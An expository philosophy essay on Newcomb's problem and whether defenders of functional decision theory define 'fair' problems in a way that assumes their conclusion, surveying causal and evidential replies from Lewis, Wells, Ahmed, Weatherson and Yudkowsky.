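# Does the fairness restriction in decision theory beg the question?

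## Newcomb's problem and the argument from performance

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure of the outcome. On each of the main theories, she should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability. The theories differ on which probability to use. This makes no difference in most everyday choices, so philosophers compare the theories on invented problems where it does. One way to compare them is to see whose followers get the best results. But an invented problem can reward almost anything, including bad reasoning, so the fairness restriction counts only results in "fair" problems. Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT), the newest of the three theories described below, rest much of their case on such results. Critics reply that these defenders define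 "fair" in a way that assumes their conclusion.

### The problem and its arithmetic

The dispute centres on a case devised by the physicist William Newcomb and first published in Nozick's (1969) *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Some time ago, a predictor studied her and forecast her choice. He put the million in B if he forecast one-boxing and left B empty if he forecast two-boxing. Nothing she does now can change what is in B. She knows all of this, and she knows that he is right 90 percent of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. She cares only about the money.

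| | He forecast one-boxing | He forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow calculates the average payoff for each kind of agent. Nine in ten one-boxers get $1,000,000 and the tenth gets nothing, for an average of 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000. Nine in ten two-boxers find box B empty and get $1,000, while the tenth gets $1,001,000, for an average of 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000.

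One-boxers would still come out ahead with a predictor much less accurate than 90 percent. If the predictor is right with probability *R*, one-boxers average *R* × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average $1,000 + (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000. Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that one-boxers average more whenever *R* is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at 60 percent, but Neal thinks he was wrong. Neal also says that fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus.

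### Three ways to reason about it

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The agent's choice has no effect on the contents of B. Let *p* be the probability she gives to the million being there. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is exactly $1,000 more for every value of *p*. The table shows the same thing without probabilities, since the lower row beats the upper row in both columns. In other words, two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing. So a follower of CDT takes both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the rationale that a good decision aims "for the good and not just signs of the good".

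Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it. For a follower of EDT, the million is 90 percent likely given that she takes one box and 10 percent likely given that she takes two. This yields the expected values already worked out, $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two, so she takes B alone. She need not believe that her choice affects what is in B, only that one-boxing is a reliable sign that B is full.

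*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) introduces FDT. An agent's decision function is the rule that turns her beliefs and aims into a choice, and FDT says she should choose as if she were setting that function's output wherever it is computed or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe that compute the same sum. Neither display causes the other, but both would read differently if the sum had a different answer. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has an accurate model of the agent, so they treat his forecast and her choice like the two displays. When she imagines taking both boxes instead of B alone, she also imagines a different forecast. She therefore calculates an expected payoff of $900,000 for taking B alone and $101,000 for taking both, and takes B alone.

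FDT's reasoning here resembles EDT's, but the two theories give different answers in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading, a follower of EDT refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A follower of FDT smokes, because the lesion is not a model of her reasoning and would be there whatever her decision function output. FDT lacks a general method for determining what depends subjunctively on what, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory.

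### Transparent boxes

Box B can also be made transparent. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, which they credit to Gary Drescher, the predictor puts the million in B only if he forecasts that the agent would take B alone *on seeing both boxes full*. An agent who follows CDT and sees both boxes full takes both, because that gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. A follower of EDT does the same, because she can already see the million and her choice gives her no further evidence about whether it is there. Neal reports that advocates of both theories widely agree that this is the rational choice.

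A follower of FDT leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million in box B, because she takes herself to be setting the output of the same function the predictor modelled when he decided whether to fill the box. Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. If her function's response to two full boxes is "B alone", then nine times in ten he fills B and she gets $1,000,000. One time in ten he wrongly leaves B empty, and she takes both boxes for $1,000, so she averages $900,100. If her function's response is "both", then nine times in ten she finds B empty and gets $1,000, and one time in ten she gets $1,001,000, so she averages $101,000.

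The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which calls the theory's advice in this case insane. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that many people have the opposite intuition about a case with the same structure. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once he is safe. Many people think he should pay when he gets there, although by then the rescue is as fixed as the contents of a transparent box. Intuition does not settle the matter, and Schwarz grants that, in a parallel case about blackmail, neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

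### Acts, policies and dispositions

An *act* is what an agent does on one occasion, such as taking both boxes now. A *policy* is a complete rule for which act she takes given each thing she might observe. The transparent problem allows four policies, because she may see B full or empty and can take B alone or both boxes in either case. The policy "B alone if it is full, both if it is empty" averages $900,100, and "both, whatever I see" averages $101,000. A *disposition* is a feature of the agent herself, built in or trained, that would lead her to act in a certain way if the occasion arose. She can have a disposition for years and never display it. A predictor could detect her disposition in advance, but not an act she has yet to perform.

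According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist may hold that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting the predictor, but that one-boxing is still irrational. These views are consistent because acquiring the disposition early causes the predictor to fill the box, while the act of one-boxing only loses the person $1,000.

With transparent boxes, who does best also depends on whether we compare acts or policies. Once an agent sees that both boxes are full, taking both pays more, but the best policy she could have brought into the room is to leave the $1,000. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance, and here the winner depends on the definition. Yudkowsky and Soares do offer a measure, which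 is the average utility an agent would get if she faced the problem repeatedly.

### The performance argument

Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason for preferring results to other standards, such as dominance. Two-boxing dominates if one holds the forecast fixed while varying the act, but one-boxing dominates if one instead holds fixed the tie between forecast and act. They conclude that every theory of this family has its own notion of dominance, and that none of these notions can be used to decide between the theories. The money an agent ends up with seems to be a more neutral test. They suggest that even a causal decision theorist would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, since its followers get more of what they want, and that it would be strange if parents had reason to hide the correct theory from their children.

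One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with a short version of this argument, "Why ain'cha rich?" The performance argument for FDT generalises it.

1. In every fair problem, followers of FDT do at least as well as followers of any other theory.
2. The theory whose followers do at least as well as any others in every fair problem is the correct theory.
3. So FDT is the correct theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares put it more cautiously. They say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, that this *suggests* FDT may be correct, and that there is still no formal criterion of fairness.

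Premise 2 also presupposes that only one theory can meet the standard, but "at least as well" allows ties. To break the tie, the argument relies on problems that each rival loses. CDT loses Newcomb's problem, and the argument uses a blackmail case against EDT. An honest predictor knows whether a homeowner has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. He sends her a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or she has termites and will not pay. A follower of EDT pays, because paying is a sign that she has no termites. The payment has no effect on termites, so over many such houses she loses the $1,000,000 as often as anyone else and also pays $1,000 whenever there are no termites.

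Without the word "fair", premise 1 is false. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone he predicts will follow EDT and nothing to anyone else. Schwarz imagines someone bent on punishing users of FDT, who offers them only bad options and worse ones while offering followers of CDT very good ones. Anyone can invent such an enemy for any theory, so no theory's followers do best in every problem, and an unrestricted premise 2 could never single out a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares make the point with "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would be rich in a world where a predictor rewarded them and no one else, but nobody would count that in favour of the rule, which is hopeless in general.

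Both sides can therefore agree that rigged problems prove nothing, but they disagree about whether Newcomb's problem is rigged. David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper, held that it penalizes rational agents for being rational. Yudkowsky and Soares hold, roughly, that a problem is fair if agents' payoffs depend on what they do and not on how they decide. Nearly every problem they cite in which FDT outperforms CDT involves a predictor or someone who reasons just as the agent does. If those problems are unfair, FDT loses most of its advantage.

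### What "begging the question" could mean here

An argument begs the question when it uses a premise that an opponent could accept only by already accepting the conclusion. Such a premise gives the opponent no reason she did not already have. The premises of every valid argument guarantee its conclusion, so that alone is not a fault. Each camp accuses the other of begging the question. Yudkowsky and Soares object that it begs the question to reply that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrationality, because whether one-boxing is irrational is the point in dispute. Schwarz also accuses them, saying there is no independent, non-question-begging criterion by which FDT always outperforms its rivals across fair problems. But "circular" can cover three complaints, and a defender would have to answer each differently.

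The objection that premise 1 assumes the conclusion fits the definition of begging the question exactly. Perhaps nobody can agree that Newcomb's problem is fair without first agreeing that the forecast depends, in the sense that matters to rational choice, on what the agent now decides. A causal decision theorist denies this. If she must give up that denial to accept premise 1, she has conceded the dispute before the payoffs are compared. To answer the objection, a defender of the argument needs a reason for calling the problem fair that she could accept while remaining a causal decision theorist.

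A separate worry is that FDT's proponents may have drawn the definition of fairness around the problems that FDT happens to win, even if everyone understands and applies the definition in the same way. Schwarz calls the reading they need "tailored to FDT". Choosing a definition this way is not strictly circular. A runner who insists on 400 metres because it is her best distance does win the race, but her win is poor evidence that she is the best runner. It would help to have a reason for choosing this class of problems that someone with no stake in FDT would share.

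Finally, premise 1 might be true by definition. Suppose "fair" meant "such that agents do best by choosing the best output of their decision function". Followers of FDT would then do best in every fair problem, because FDT tells them to choose that output. No case could count as evidence for or against premise 1, and premise 2 would mean only that one ought to choose as FDT prescribes. A fair problem in which followers of FDT do worse than their rivals would show that premise 1 is not true by definition, but it would also show that premise 1 is false.

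## Why causal decision theorists call Newcomb's problem unfair

Causal decision theorists answered the performance argument long before anyone made it on behalf of FDT. They accept that one-boxers end up richer. But a million dollars is usually available to a one-boxer and usually not to a two-boxer, and neither can change that at the time of choice. Causal decision theorists conclude that, because the two groups face different options, comparing their winnings can't show who chose better.

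### Rewards for predicted irrationality

The charge of unfairness goes back to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). They concluded that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards the irrationality he predicts, then irrational people will get rich. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), adding that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million, because there were no millions to be had when they chose. He also suggested saying that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, to avoid implying that the irrational act causes the prize. James M. Joyce endorsed the reply in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), and Ahmed calls it the "opportunity defence" in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019).

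Lewis then asked whether everyone, including one-boxers, must admit that a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich. To find out, he tried to build a mirror image of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor convincingly announces that he will leave a million if and only if he predicts the choice that EDT counts as irrational, whichever that is.

There can't be a version of Newcomb's problem in which a reliable predictor leaves the million only when he predicts a choice that is irrational by EDT. A follower of EDT prefers one box if one-boxing makes the million more probable than two-boxing does by more than 0.001, because the $1,000 she would give up is a thousandth of the million. If one-boxing were irrational, the predictor would reward it, so the million would be nearly certain if she took one box and nearly ruled out if she took two. One-boxing would then be rational,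 which is a contradiction. Supposing that two-boxing is irrational leads to the same contradiction. If the two choices were exactly tied, neither would be irrational, so he would never leave the million. But then two-boxing would be better by $1,000, so they wouldn't be tied.

So a follower of EDT can't be sure, as she chooses, that the predictor has richly rewarded the choice her theory forbids. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem knows that the predictor rewards the choice her theory calls irrational, and she takes both boxes anyway. Lewis concluded with regret that the dispute was a standoff, because each side can consistently keep its view of whether the one-boxers' wealth proves anything. He defended his right to ignore the taunt, but he did not claim to have given one-boxers a reason to stop making it. Terence Horgan, an opponent of CDT, also called the dispute a stalemate in 1985.

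### Blue eyes and fair coins

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), tries to get past a standoff. He begins with a case he calls Bluecomb, which uses the boxes from Newcomb's problem. Instead of someone predicting the agent's choice, a reliable observer puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that she has blue eyes. Two agents play every month. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box, and Green, who has green eyes, always takes both. Almost every month Blue makes $1,000,000 and Green makes $1,000. Yet Blue forgoes $1,000 each time, while Green could not have done any better.

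Bluecomb is aimed at one reading of the performance argument. Some one-boxers argue that a choice is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. Wells objects that this premise begs the question, because "expected return" here is just the quantity we should maximize according to EDT. He thinks the argument does better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer on average, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they choose rationally while two-boxers don't. The matching explanation is plainly false in Bluecomb, where Blue is rich because of her eyes.

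He then applies this to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor works from a brain scan and fills the box when he finds a certain neural property, E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. One-boxers are then rich because people with E usually find a full box, not because of how well they choose.

Wells still holds that wealth is sometimes evidence of rationality. In his Coin Toss case, a box holds either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, depending on an earlier toss of a fair coin. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Watson takes it for free and averages 0.5 × $6,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = $1,000 a month. Dudley pays and averages a loss of $2,000 a month. Dudley's poverty is a sign of bad decisions, because he had the same chances as Watson.

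Under the equal opportunity condition, we can draw conclusions about rationality from average winnings only if the agents we compare face equally good circumstances. Wells defines a "circumstance" as a full account of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. Her acts have no causal influence on which circumstance she is in, and he treats it as part of the situation she is given.

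Coin Toss meets this condition, but Newcomb's problem doesn't. With a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, 90 out of 100 one-boxers face a full box, but only 10 out of 100 two-boxers do. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe the causalist's point in terms of rooms. Among people who walk into a room with a full box, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same is true among people who walk into a room with an empty box. One-boxers do better overall only because they are more likely to walk into a room with a full box.

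### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells also wants a case that meets his condition but still leaves followers of EDT poorer. He starts with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing, and must pay a fee if she would rather not look. A follower of EDT knows that if she looks she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and that a good predictor will have foreseen this and left the box empty. If she doesn't look, she will take one box and probably find the million. At 90 percent accuracy, not looking is worth $900,000 to her and looking is worth $101,000, so she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. This seems foolish, but the predictor still controls the money, so she ends up richer than a follower of CDT, who looks for free and usually finds the box empty.

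In the final version, which he calls Newcomb Coin Toss, the predictor controls only a light. A fair coin puts the $6,000 cheque or the $4,000 invoice in the box, as before. Then the predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay $3,000 for the box or take it for free, and sets the light by this rule:

| | He forecast that she takes it for free | He forecast that she pays $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | On or off, by a coin toss |
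| Invoice in the box | On or off, by a coin toss | Light off |

The agent may look at the light for free before she decides about the box. If she wants to decide without seeing it, she must pay $2,000.

It is strange that anyone would pay this fee, so we will go through what happens to a follower of EDT who looks. For simplicity, we assume that the predictor is never wrong.

Suppose the light is on. If she pays $3,000 for the box, she learns that he forecast she would pay. After that forecast, the light can be on only if the box holds the cheque, so she is certain to gain $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If she takes the box for free, she learns that he forecast she would do that. The cheque is then only two-thirds likely to be in the box, so her expected gain is 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667. This is less than $3,000, so she pays for the box.

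If the light is off, taking the box for free would make her certain that it holds the invoice, a loss of $4,000. If she pays for it, there is a one-third chance that it holds the cheque, so her expected result is 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000, a loss of about $3,667. This is the smaller loss, so she pays again.

Before she looks, however, she can see that paying for the box is a bad policy. The coin is fair, so she would lose $2,000 on average if she paid $3,000 for the box, and gain $1,000 on average if she took it for free. She knows that if she looks, she will pay the $3,000 whatever the light shows. If she pays a $2,000 fee to avoid looking, she will take the box for free and average $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000. This loss is smaller, so she pays the fee.

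A follower of CDT does not have this problem. She may learn something from the light about what is in the box, but paying for the box leaves her $3,000 worse off whatever it contains. She will take it for free whatever the light shows, so she has no reason to pay the $2,000 fee, and she gains $1,000 on average. Wells confirms these averages in an appendix, where he also relaxes the assumption of a perfect predictor. At 99 percent reliability, a follower of EDT still pays $3,000 for the box after seeing the light, because the expected value of paying is about $200 higher than that of not paying. Over the whole problem, she still loses $1,000 on average, while the follower of CDT gains $1,000.

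The predictor can't have influenced the odds, because the coin settles what is in the box before he arrives. Wells finds no answer to the argument and gives up EDT. FDT avoids the problem because the contents of the box depend on neither the agent's decision function nor her act. A follower of FDT therefore has no reason to pay $3,000 for a box she can have for free, and she does as well as the causalist.

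### Do the two agents face the same problem?

An evidentialist may object that followers of EDT lose money here only because they can't commit themselves in advance. If they could commit at the start to "look, then take the box for free", EDT would favour doing so, and they would do as well as anyone. Wells answers that followers of CDT can't commit themselves in advance either, yet they still do better, so an inability both groups share can't explain why followers of EDT end up poorer.

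Ahmed (2020) gives the more serious reply in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. He denies that the example contains any single decision problem in which EDT's followers do worse than CDT's with the same opportunities. He says it can be turned into four decision problems, and in each EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's, though typically with better opportunities. He also claims to have his own case in which CDT's followers have the same opportunities as EDT's and end up poorer.

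The objection depends on what each agent believes at the first stage. As Weatherson (2024) reports it in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, one agent knows that she will use EDT later and the other knows that she will use CDT, so they have different evidence about something relevant to whether they should pay the fee. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed that the two therefore do not face the same decision problem.

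Weatherson isn't persuaded, because in Newcomb's problem too, a causalist expects an empty box and an evidentialist expects a full one. If that kind of difference makes a comparison unfair, the performance argument fails in Newcomb's problem, the case it was meant for. This seems right against anyone who uses the argument in Newcomb's problem but rejects it in Wells's. Still, an evidentialist might say that the cases differ, since the EDT follower in Wells's case pays the fee only because she foresees her later choice, whereas nobody in Newcomb's problem needs to foresee her own choice to make it.

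Isaacs and Levinstein have their own case against EDT, which involves no predictor. John's captors flip a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds a light flashes, and the probability that it flashes red is 90 percent if the coin landed tails and 10 percent if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is also red. His captors wipe his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

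If John doesn't pay, a red light makes him 90 percent confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, he may have rigged the red light himself, so it is weaker evidence. In one precise version of the case, his confidence falls to about 87 percent. A follower of EDT therefore pays, while followers of CDT and FDT keep their dollar. People who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't, and they end up a dollar poorer.

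### Can one be unlucky in one's own choice?

These cases are a problem for EDT, but they don't show that Newcomb's problem is unfair. To show that, causalists need the comparison with Bluecomb. The obvious difficulty is that Blue did not choose her eye colour, whereas a one-boxer chooses how many boxes to take. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor penalizes two-boxers, whatever their decision theory, rather than rational agents as such.

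Wells answers that the predictor rewards having E, that nobody chooses her neural properties, and that choosing one box is only a symptom of having E. The strength of this answer depends on what sort of property E is.

The comparison with eye colour is a good one if E merely happens to go with one-boxing and plays no part in the choice, as a birthmark might. But it is hard to see how a scan for such a trait could stay reliable about people who think hard about the problem, read some decision theory and change their minds. To stay reliable, the scan would have to detect whatever in an agent settles her choice, which may include how she weighs reasons. It is much less natural to call that luck, like having blue eyes.

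A follower of FDT can accept part of the charge that Newcomb's problem is unfair. She thinks her decision doesn't affect a trait that is merely correlated with her choice, just as it doesn't affect the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. So she can agree with Wells and take both boxes if the predictor looks only for such a trait, but she won't agree if he has an accurate model of her reasoning.

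The agents also differ in what they know. In Bluecomb the agent knows what colour her eyes are, so taking one box gives her no further evidence about the million, and as Wells himself points out, EDT tells her to take both. In Newcomb's problem she doesn't know whether she has E. If she knew, EDT would tell her to take both boxes there too. Bluecomb is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks the richer group is always the more rational one, but a weaker reply to an evidentialist, who already has a reason to treat the cases differently.

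Intuition doesn't help much either. Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, imagines a building full of electrical outlets that scan the brains of passers-by. If an outlet predicts that someone will touch it, it shocks them if they do and gives them a slightly worse shock if they don't. If it predicts that they won't touch it, it is harmless and plays a pleasant tune if touched. Touching is better whichever prediction the outlet has made, so Professor Causey puts his finger in every outlet he passes. He gets a shock each time and has never heard the tune, while students who know no decision theory walk by unharmed.

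Causey can use the opportunity defence word for word. All the outcomes open to him involve a shock, and he takes the mildest. Put this way, the defence sounds like a poor excuse. But Elga also describes an evidentialist, Professor Evidentia, who prepares to shock a visitor for the visitor's own good, because doing so would be evidence that a predicting device had spared the visitor twenty shocks the week before. The visitor remembers what happened last week and begs her to stop. Elga holds that the two cases differ only in inessential details, and suspects that these details mislead our intuitions in at least one of them.

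### Does equal opportunity assume CDT?

The equal opportunity condition starts from a principle nearly everyone would accept, that we shouldn't judge a decision by things it makes no difference to. Wells then treats everything the agent's acts can't *cause* as outside her control. But someone could accept this principle and reject Wells's reading of it. A follower of EDT could say that a decision makes a difference, in the sense that matters, to whatever it is evidence for. A follower of FDT could say that it makes a difference wherever someone computes or predicts the same function. On either reading, the contents of box B are not part of the background that has to be equal, so Newcomb's problem is fair.

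The mathematics shows how much the causal reading builds in. Write K for a circumstance and u(A, K) for how good it is to do act A in K. In the formulation that Wells gives, the two theories tell an agent to maximize these sums, taken over all the possible circumstances:

- EDT: V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)
- CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Suppose a problem involves a single choice and gives everyone equal opportunity, and the probabilities match the actual frequencies. Each circumstance is then equally common among people who choose different acts, so P(K | A) equals P(K). The two sums are therefore the same, and the average payoff of each act is the quantity CDT tells us to maximize. So no one can do better on average than a follower of CDT in such a problem. This is true by definition, and critics say the same of FDT's claim to win every fair problem.

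This also explains why Wells needed a two-stage problem. In a single choice with equal opportunity, the same option is always best under both EDT and CDT, so such a choice can't be used to compare them. He makes their results differ by placing the light between the coin and the choice.

Whether the circularity is a problem depends on how the condition is used. Lewis only needed to show that a causalist can consistently keep her view despite the taunt, and for that purpose she is entitled to her own account of what she controls. But if she offers the condition to one-boxers as a neutral rule for comparing theories, she is asking them to agree first that they don't control what is in the box, which is what they dispute.

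Newcomb Coin Toss avoids the objection that the condition assumes CDT. Before the agent sees the light, the chance that the box holds the cheque is one half whether she will pay for it or take it for free. An evidentialist therefore has to grant that the opportunities for money are equal by her own standard as well as by the causalist's. She can still object, with Ahmed, that the agents hold different beliefs.

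Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* answers the opportunity defence more bluntly. Schwarz discusses it at length in *Why ain'cha rich?*. Ahmed grants that the agent would get more by taking both boxes, whatever the opaque box holds, but he thinks this "looks beside the point". He says that causalists "just intuit" that it matters what would happen if one acted otherwise, and that they hold to this even though people who attend to it consistently end up with less.

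Schwarz, who defends two-boxing, replies that evidentialists likewise just intuit that what matters is how things *will* be if one does act otherwise, and that they hold to this even though it costs them a guaranteed $1,000. When Ahmed complains that causalists have no non-question-begging reason to compare only people who face the same box contents, Schwarz agrees, but adds that Ahmed has no such reason for his own comparison either.

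Later, in the paper on Frankfurt cases, Ahmed criticizes the word "opportunity" itself. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt invented these cases to show that people can be responsible for acts they could not have avoided. In one version, Black wants Jones to vote for Obama and has put a chip in Jones's brain. The chip monitors for a sign that must appear before Jones could choose to vote for McCain. If the sign appears, Black will step in and change the vote. It never appears, Jones votes for Obama of his own accord, and Black does nothing. Many people would say Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

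Ahmed keeps the chip and changes what Black does with it. Jones can now press a button marked O, which pays $1,000, or one marked M, which pays nothing. If the chip detects the sign that must come before a choice of M, Black arranges for Jones to get $1,000,000 as well, whichever button he presses. This is a Newcomb problem, with M in the role of one-boxing. The sign doesn't appear, and Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to get the million, because nothing prevented him from pressing M, and Black had made sure that he could not press M *without* getting the million.

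A causalist will answer that Jones would have got nothing by pressing M, because the sign had not appeared. Ahmed concedes that Jones had no opportunity to get the million in one sense, where opportunity depends on what would have happened with everything the act can't cause held fixed. But in that sense Jones did have an opportunity to vote for McCain in the original story, because Black had seen no sign and would not have interfered. Causalists can't say both that Black took away Jones's opportunity to vote for McCain and that the two-boxer had no opportunity to be rich. Some will happily give up the first claim, so the argument has no force against them.

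Even so, lacking an opportunity in the causal sense may not be much of an excuse. Ahmed describes a version of Newcomb's problem by William MacAskill, in which the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million terminally ill children and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Someone takes both boxes and the children die. He can truthfully say that the opaque box held no wish when he chose, but Ahmed thinks it reasonable to blame him anyway.

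### Do performance arguments prove too much?

Weatherson would like both camps to stop arguing that a theory is better because its followers end up richer. He says that for almost any two theories, someone can construct a case in which one does better on average and another case in which it does worse. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, similarly holds that evidentialists' greater winnings in Newcomb problems don't vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't generalize.

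In Weatherson's own example, an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then publicly says "Up" or "Down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin hears what she says and guesses how it landed. He has also forecast her strategy, meaning what she would say on heads and what she would say on tails, and he is almost never wrong about it. Her payoffs, in units of value, are these:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
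|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, and she says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, and she says Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, and she says Down | 0 | 44 |

Everybody says Up on heads, so the theories can differ only about tails. If the demon has forecast that she says Up either way, he learns nothing about the coin from her answer and guesses at random, so saying Up on tails is worth (40 + 28) / 2 = 34. If he has forecast Down on tails, saying Down reveals that the coin landed tails, and she gets 44. A follower of EDT expects the forecast to match whatever she does, so she compares 34 with 44 and says Down. She gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42.

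CDT is a family of theories that recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem but different choices in cases like this one. Weatherson uses the version Gallow defends, on which the agent adds up what each answer would be worth under the two possible forecasts. Up comes to 34 + 40 = 74 and Down to 22 + 44 = 66, so the agent says Up on tails too. Because she always says Up, the demon learns nothing from her answers and has to guess at random every time. She averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127, three times what the evidentialist gets.

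Changing the 400 in the table to 10 doesn't affect either agent's behaviour, since Up is still the better answer on heads. But it lowers the causalist's average to 29.5, while the evidentialist's stays at 42. Which theory performs better therefore depends on a number that is irrelevant to the only decision they disagree about. Weatherson argues that performance arguments are about which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset, whereas EDT and CDT are both about what to do from here on. Neither theory can therefore consistently appeal to performance arguments.

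He limits this conclusion to theories of that kind, and says his paper gives no reason to reject performance arguments made by defenders of views like FDT, which he rejects on other grounds. The restriction matters because a follower of FDT treats her whole strategy as the thing she is choosing, and the demon forecasts that strategy. With 400 in the table she would say Up on both heads and tails, and with 10 she would say Down on tails, so she matches the better of her two rivals in both versions. Whether that counts in favour of FDT depends on whether an agent who has already seen the coin land tails should still care how her strategy would have done on heads.

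## How defenders of FDT define a fair problem

Wells compares agents only if they start from equally good circumstances. Defenders of FDT instead call a problem fair if the payoffs depend on what an agent chooses, not on how she reaches her choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky published versions of this idea in 2008, in 2010 and, with Nate Soares, in 2017. The wording changed each time, and so did the range of problems that count as fair.

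### Early versions

In his 2008 blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky considers the charge that the predictor, Omega, rewards irrational people. He can imagine a being who rewards only people with a certain gene, or only people who choose the last option in alphabetical order *because* it is last. But Omega, he writes, "just cares where we go, not how we got there", and fills box B for anyone he expects to take only that box, whatever their reasons.

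The post also makes an argument about envy. Joyce imagines a two-boxer, Rachel, who admits to the one-boxer Irene that she wishes she were the type who leaves the $1,000. Joyce thinks Rachel can safely admit this because she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing Irene's choice. Yudkowsky answers that Rachel envies only Irene's choice and should just make the same one. Rachel can reply that this would not get her what Irene got, since her own box is already empty. So the argument will persuade her only if she already thinks the forecast depends on her choice in some sense that matters.

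In *Timeless Decision Theory*, which sets out a forerunner of FDT, Yudkowsky (2010) calls a problem fair if he would think poorly of the rationality of an agent who does worse in it than other agents. The agent must do worse systematically, not through bad luck, and be able to foresee it.

Two of his examples show why some problems aren't fair. In the first, a superintelligence that can read thoughts offers an agent $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B, and will kill her daughter unless she chooses by alphabetical order. Taking box A to save her daughter doesn't count as choosing by alphabetical order. In the second, people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and usually die of throat abscesses, although chewing gum lowers the risk for everyone. The abscesses kill 89 percent of carriers who chew and 99 percent of those who don't, compared with 8 and 11 percent of non-carriers. A carrier who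 chews is far more likely to die than a non-carrier who abstains, but not because she reasoned badly.

His proposed test is whether a problem is "decision-determined", meaning that the rules that fix the payoff refer to nothing about the agent except what sort of choice she makes in a decision she faces. In Newcomb's problem the rules refer to her choice twice, once when the predictor fills the box and again when she takes her boxes, but never to her name, her genes or her way of thinking.

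The test concerns a problem's rules, so a record of past results can't settle whether the problem passes. Suppose that everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. Only the choice may matter, or B may make people of another genotype ill for just a day and, by coincidence, none of them has taken it. A problem can also pass when two one-boxers leave with different sums, as long as they had the same chances.

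Yudkowsky also describes a narrower class of "action-determined" problems, in which the payoff depends only on acts the agent has already performed. He says nobody can outperform a follower of CDT in this class, and he finds "a scent of justice" in holding people accountable only for what they have done. Newcomb's problem is outside this class because the predictor responds to a choice the agent has yet to make.

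Yudkowsky defends the wider class by returning to the traveller in the desert. In his version, the driver would spend $20 on food and petrol to rescue the traveller and wants $100 in return. The driver is selfish, has no opinion about rationality, and only wants to tell people who will pay from people who won't, as real people often do. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only a strange and arbitrary being would care about predicted choices. But Yudkowsky concedes that a real rescue would not be purely decision-determined, because some people may blush more readily than others due to how they reason, and some wrongly believe they will pay.

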